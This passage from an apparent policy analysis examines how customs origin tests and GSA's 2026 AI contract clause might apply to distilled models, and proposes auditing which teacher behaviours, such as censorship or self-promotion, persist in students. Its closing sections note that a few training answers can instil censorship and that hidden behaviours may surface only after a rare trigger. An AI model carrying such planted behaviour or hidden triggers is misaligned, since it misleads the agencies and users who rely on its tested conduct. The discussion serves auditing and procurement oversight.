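The rule is also hard to reconcile with *Energizer*. Programmers write source code for a particular program, so it has a pre-determined use before anyone compiles it, just as the flashlight parts did before assembly. Customs did not discuss *Energizer* in either 2025 ruling. It could argue that compiling produces something the computer can run, while the flashlight parts remained recognisable. But a court that followed *Energizer* closely might disagree.

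### Loading software onto a device

Customs treats copying a finished program onto a device differently from building the program. In a ruling published in the Federal Register (2015), it considered four ways of making an HP laptop. Most of the main components came from one country, called Country A in the public version. In two of the four, HP did some of the assembly elsewhere. In the other two, workers finished all the hardware in Country A, and HP loaded the operating system and the BIOS (start-up software) in another country.

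HP argued that the laptop could not work without the BIOS. Customs still assigned all four versions to Country A, because merely downloading software is not programming, which involves "writing, testing and implementing code". This held even for the version where HP wrote and loaded the BIOS in the same country. Programming gives a blank memory chip its function, but the laptop already had its form and purpose before the software was loaded.

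### Downloads and tariff codes

A disc containing software has a tariff classification, but a download normally doesn't, because the American tariff schedule excludes telecommunications transmissions from the goods it covers. A tariff-shift rule therefore can't apply directly to software sent and sold online, since neither the source code nor the finished program has a tariff classification to change. The substantial transformation test doesn't depend on tariff classifications, so customs could use it to rule on the origin of AvePoint's programs for government purchasing. Customs also found that FLY Server was exempt from the rules on origin labels.

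The programs in these rulings were all compiled from source code. An AI model's weights come from training instead, so the rulings could be applied to a model only by analogy.

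## Applying the origin tests to distilled models and government purchasing

In March 2026, the US General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other federal agencies buy from, proposed an origin rule for AI that would have required contractors to use only "American AI systems". The proposal did not mention distillation, and GSA has rewritten it twice since.

### GSA's clause on American AI

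Products on GSA's main purchasing schedule already had to meet an origin rule. The Trade Agreements Act generally applies to them and lets contractors offer products from designated foreign countries, according to Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*. Customs issued its AvePoint and Unifyia rulings for purchases under the Act.

The March draft was much stricter. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) defined American systems as those "developed and produced in the United States". It banned foreign systems from contract work, including any AI components "manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-U.S. entities". The one-line definition settled very little, because the draft didn't define a component or say how much of the development had to be American. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gives the example of an American company's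 model that uses training data labelled in Kenya, open-source components from around the world, chips made in Taiwan and servers in Virginia. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) says the draft left "American AI Systems" undefined, which isn't quite right.

GSA dropped the ban in its June draft. Contractors would instead have to "maximize" their use of language models that met three criteria, which Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, set out:

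- A company incorporated in the United States, and subject to its laws, develops, manages and operates the model.
- No foreign government can force anyone to disclose government data or sensitive operational details. No entity under the direction, influence or control of an adversary government, such as China's, may develop or operate the core model.
- Incidental foreign components, such as open-source software and published research, are acceptable if they bring no security risk or foreign control.

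The software association BSA still wanted GSA to remove the foreign-origin restrictions on open-source components. PSC (2026), which represents government contractors, welcomed the move to risk-based screening but said that imposing the clause's terms on developers of open-weight models was unworkable. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia also objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI. An Nvidia executive wrote that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". Nvidia has built some of its models on Alibaba's weights, so it would benefit from a rule that ignored authorship.

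GSA announced the clause's final text on September 28, and it took effect on October 19, according to Covington's *Inside Government Contracts*. The clause is a "class deviation", a departure from GSA's normal regulations that remains policy until the agency withdraws it or makes it a regulation. GSA has not yet put it through formal rulemaking.

Under the final clause, a contractor does not have to pass on terms about origin or foreign control to suppliers of "fully open" models. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* explains that the developer of such a model must publish the model's training data and code as well as its weights. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that models with only published weights don't get the exemption. It does not say whether the final clause kept June's preference for American developers.

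### An American model with a Chinese teacher

The drafts treat Inkling, an American model trained partly on answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, differently. The March draft banned foreign "AI components", so Inkling's status depended on whether Kimi's answers counted as one. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that critics thought the ban covered foreign open-source data. On that reading, a contractor could not have used Inkling.

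The draft probably allowed a contractor to use Inkling. It banned foreign systems "in the performance of this contract", and no part of Kimi, Inkling's Chinese teacher model, runs when an agency uses Inkling. But a cautious contractor might still have avoided Inkling, because GSA could have argued that a model with a Chinese teacher was not wholly "developed" in the United States.

Inkling has a stronger case under the June draft. An American company developed it and pre-trained its base, so Moonshot did not develop the core model in any ordinary sense. Kimi's answers might count as an incidental foreign component, like published research. It would be hard to call them incidental if they had produced half of the improvement, as A's answers did for Model S. The contractor would also have to assess whether Kimi's answers brought any security risk.

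An American model built on Chinese weights would be less likely to meet the criteria. Some of Nvidia's Nemotron models started from Alibaba's Qwen, so Alibaba developed much of the core model. If GSA considered Alibaba subject to the Chinese government's influence, those models would not meet the criteria, while Nemotron models built on Nvidia's own base could.

Neither draft gave the teacher model's owner any duties. The June draft placed duties on whoever develops, hosts, configures or delivers the model, and Moonshot does none of these for Inkling. The final clause extends the duties only to subcontractors that handle government data. Moonshot would receive no such data as long as Inkling did not forward requests to Kimi.

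The March draft also had a rule against distillation, but for the government's protection. Contractors could not train models on government data, including the answers a model gave to government users. GSA evidently understood that outputs are useful for training, yet the draft did not require a contractor to disclose whose outputs its model was trained on.

### Where Model S comes from

The customs tests give a more definite answer than "developed and produced", although the results differ between tests. Customs treats compiling a program as the step that confers origin. If a training run is like compiling, Model S first becomes a product of country B, where firm B turned text into a working model, and then a product of country C, because firm C did the last training run. Every later fine-tuning would move the origin again.

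Under this approach, Firm A's answers would not affect the distilled model's origin. In the Unifyia case, customs ruled that a program was American even though a team in India had written 80% of its source code.

Training is more plausibly a transformation than compiling is, because a compiler translates instructions that programmers have already written, while training produces abilities that nobody wrote down. Training is also harder to inspect. An engineer can read source code to learn what the compiled program will do, but reading training data doesn't reveal every trait that a student model will acquire. The teacher's influence can therefore remain in the student even after it no longer counts toward origin under customs law.

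C's step might not be enough to confer origin. It cost $0.2m, less than 1% of the total, and used about 0.1% of the operations. Customs could compare it to loading an operating system onto a finished laptop, which doesn't change the laptop's origin. But C altered the weights themselves, so a closer precedent is the court decision on forged tool parts, which kept their origin even though heat treatment changed the metal's properties. On either comparison, Model S remains a product of B.

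If customs counted every training run, a developer could change a model's origin for very little money. A company in B that wanted to sell an "American" model could pay an American firm to tune it briefly on servers in Virginia. GSA's June criteria would make this harder, because the American firm would not have developed the core model.

#### A substitute for tariff shift

Downloaded models have no tariff codes, so to test for a change in classification, a government would have to create its own classes of AI product, such as training text, base models, general assistants and specialised assistants. A model would then originate in the last country where every foreign input had moved into a new class.

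Under such a rule, A's answers change class in B, from "training text" to "general assistant", so the teacher again doesn't affect the model's origin. The origin stays in B if C sells another general assistant, but moves to C if C sells a health assistant, because that is a different class. C could exploit this by adding a few thousand medical examples and a new label to what is otherwise the same model.

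Classes based on test scores would be harder to fake by relabelling a model, but they would still be easy to game. Suppose the top class starts at a score of 70. B could stop training when Model S reached 69 and let C add the last point, which would make C the country of origin. Classes based on computing power would have a similar problem. B's pre-training used exactly 10^25 operations, so any further training would move the model into a class for "more than 10^25".

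#### Value content

B accounts for $30.5m of the $32.2m cost, or about 95%, so it meets a 35% threshold if Model S is worth what it cost. If buyers valued the model at more than about $87m, B's costs would be less than 35% of its value, and no country would qualify.

| Test | Assumption | Origin of Model S |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial transformation | Every training run is like compiling | C |
| Substantial transformation | C's tuning is only finishing work | B |
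| Change of model class | C sells a general assistant | B |
| Change of model class | C sells a health assistant, which is a separate class | C |
| 35% value content | The model is worth its cost of $32.2m | B |
| 35% value content | The model is worth more than about $87m | None |

Country A is not the origin in any row. A's firm made text, and another firm made the model.

### How large the teacher's share is

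A rule could ignore where the last step happened and measure the teacher's contribution directly. The result would depend almost entirely on the unit of measurement.

| Measure | Calculation | Teacher's share |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $1.5m of $32.2m | 4.7% |
| Computing | 10^23 of about 1.01 × 10^25 operations | About 1% |
| Final score | 15 of 70 points | 21% |
| Gain in score | 15 of 30 points | 50% |
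| Gain in score, compared with free open-weight answers | 4 of 30 points | 13% |

Even the 1% for computing overstates A's share, because B did that computing when it trained on A's answers. A used far less computing to write them.

Cost is also an unreliable measure. If B had used false accounts and paid nothing, A's share of the cost would be zero, even though the weights would be identical. If B had instead downloaded a free base model, the total cost would fall to $2.2m and A's share would rise from 4.7% to 68%, although A had sold the same answers. The base model's developer would have a share of zero, but its weights would make up nearly all of the finished product. No country would then satisfy a rule like the one for Bahrain, since A never made a model and B's share would be only 23%.

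The last three rows measure what the model can do, which is closer to what people argue about. These measurements need a control, and changing only the control lowers A's share of the gain from 50% to 13%. A developer who wanted to minimise the teacher model's role would choose the control that gives 13%.

### Other lineages

Cursor built Composer 2 on another firm's open-weight model, Kimi K2.5. An employee estimates that the Kimi model accounts for about a quarter of Composer 2's computing. If Cursor trained Composer 2 in the United States, it is American under the compiling analogy and under a 35% threshold based on computing. It is Chinese if officials look for the most important component, as customs did with the printer whose main circuit board came from Japan. The Chinese label seems more useful to an agency worried about hidden flaws in the weights, because a fine-tuned model keeps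 most of its parent's.

When a company distils its own model into a smaller one, both models usually come from the same company and country, and every origin test gives the same answer. But suppose an American company trained the smaller model in a foreign data centre. Under the compiling analogy, the model would be foreign, even though it never left the company. It might also have failed GSA's March definition, since the company did not produce it in the United States. The June draft would have treated it as American because of who developed and operated it.

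If Moonshot trained Kimi on Claude's answers, as Anthropic alleges, then Inkling is an American model trained on a Chinese model that was trained on an American one. Inkling is American under the compiling analogy, because its developer did the last training in the United States. If officials instead traced origin through the teacher models, they would have to choose where to stop, since one step back would lead to Kimi and two steps back to Claude. Customs law has no rule for tracing influence through successive products.

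### Is the customs analogy useful?

Customs law has tools for deciding origin that AI policy lacks. Officials and lawyers know what "substantial transformation" means, even if they disagree about particular products. Trade agreements have numerical thresholds, and many allow a small amount of foreign material. A similar allowance for AI would prevent a single answer from another model in the training data from changing a model's origin. A company can also ask customs for a ruling before it sells to the government, as AvePoint did.

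The burden of proof may be the most valuable thing to borrow. Cyber Power lost on five of its six products because its documents were inadequate. A developer that had to prove its origin claims in the same way would have a strong reason to keep training logs, invoices and earlier versions of the model.

GSA may also need an origin test soon, even a flawed one. Covington reports that President Trump issued a memorandum in September that aims to remove Canadian-origin items from government purchasing but gives few details about how. If the memorandum covers software, somebody will have to decide whether an American model built on a Canadian base model counts as Canadian.

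The main difficulty is that customs law assigns a product to one country so that officials can charge a single rate of duty. Deciding whether Model S is safe, whether A should pay for its advice or whether B broke a contract doesn't require a single country. Those decisions may concern several firms at once, and the location of the last training run doesn't settle any of them.

Foreign content that makes up a small share of a model's value can also have a large effect on its behaviour. The ten answers that taught Naseh and colleagues' student model to censor the topic of Taiwan would cost $15 at the price B paid A, so any allowance for minor foreign content would permit them. In CTGT's test, a student model picked up none of its Chinese teacher's censorship, but a strict ban on foreign content might still have excluded that student.

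A defender of origin rules can reply that governments worry about control as well as behaviour. That is a good reason to care who operates a model, because the operator can read an agency's questions, change the model later or obey a foreign government's order. When GSA asked for comments on its June draft, it raised the risk that someone could covertly change a model without any change of contractor. But a teacher's owner has no such continuing access to a student. It can affect the student only through the answers it supplied before training, or through any answers the developer buys from it for later updates. GSA's June criteria address this concern better than a customs test does, because they mostly cover who controls the model now.

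### Testing which behaviours persist

A more informative test would identify particular behaviours that the student got from its teacher and still has. For each behaviour, an auditor could calculate

$$\text{inherited share} = \frac{\text{student's rate} - \text{control's rate}}{\text{teacher's rate} - \text{control's rate}}.$$

A share of 0 means the teacher's data had no effect, and 1 means the student is as far from the control as the teacher is. In CTGT's published figures, the gap in evasiveness between Chinese topics and matched topics was 45.45 points for the DeepSeek teacher, 0.26 for the self-taught control and −1.39 for the student with DeepSeek's hints. That gives an inherited share of about −0.04, so the student inherited none of the censorship.

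To see whether a behaviour persists, the auditor would repeat the measurement after later training. Suppose A's teacher recommends A's own products in 40% of relevant answers, B's control does so in 2% and Model S in 21%. The inherited share is 0.5. If the rate in C's version is 6%, and C's tuning leaves the control at 2%, the share has fallen to about 0.1, although the model's lineage is unchanged.

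For Model S, the test would be affordable. Training a control on B's own answers costs about $0.5m, and giving it C's tuning costs another $0.2m, for a total of about 2% of what Model S cost. The auditor also has to ask enough questions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, at the usual 5% significance level, each model needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

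answers. About 40 are enough to tell 21% from 2%. To tell 6 dangerous answers in 1,000 from 4, the auditor needs about 19,500 from each model. Even at the $1.50 per answer that B paid A, this would cost less than $60,000, plus the cost of grading.

Other models would be much more expensive to test. If B had mixed A's answers into its pre-training data, a proper control would need another $30m pre-training run. A model with five teachers would need at least five controls, each leaving one teacher out, and more if the teachers' effects depended on each other. A hobbyist who spent $500 on fine-tuning could not afford these controls. The auditor also has to know which behaviours to look for, including ones that are related to the teacher's known traits but not identical to them.

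An agency deciding only whether to buy a model can skip the control, because it needs to know how the model behaves, not where the behaviour came from. The final GSA clause already reserves the government's right to run automated tests for bias, truthfulness and safety, as Will reports. It also gives contractors seven days to disclose a change that materially weakens a model's safeguards. The automated tests apply equally to Inkling, to a model built on Qwen and to a model with no teacher. They could still miss a behaviour that appears only after a rare trigger, so an agency would want to know the model's lineage in order to test for the triggers most likely to have come from a particular teacher or base.
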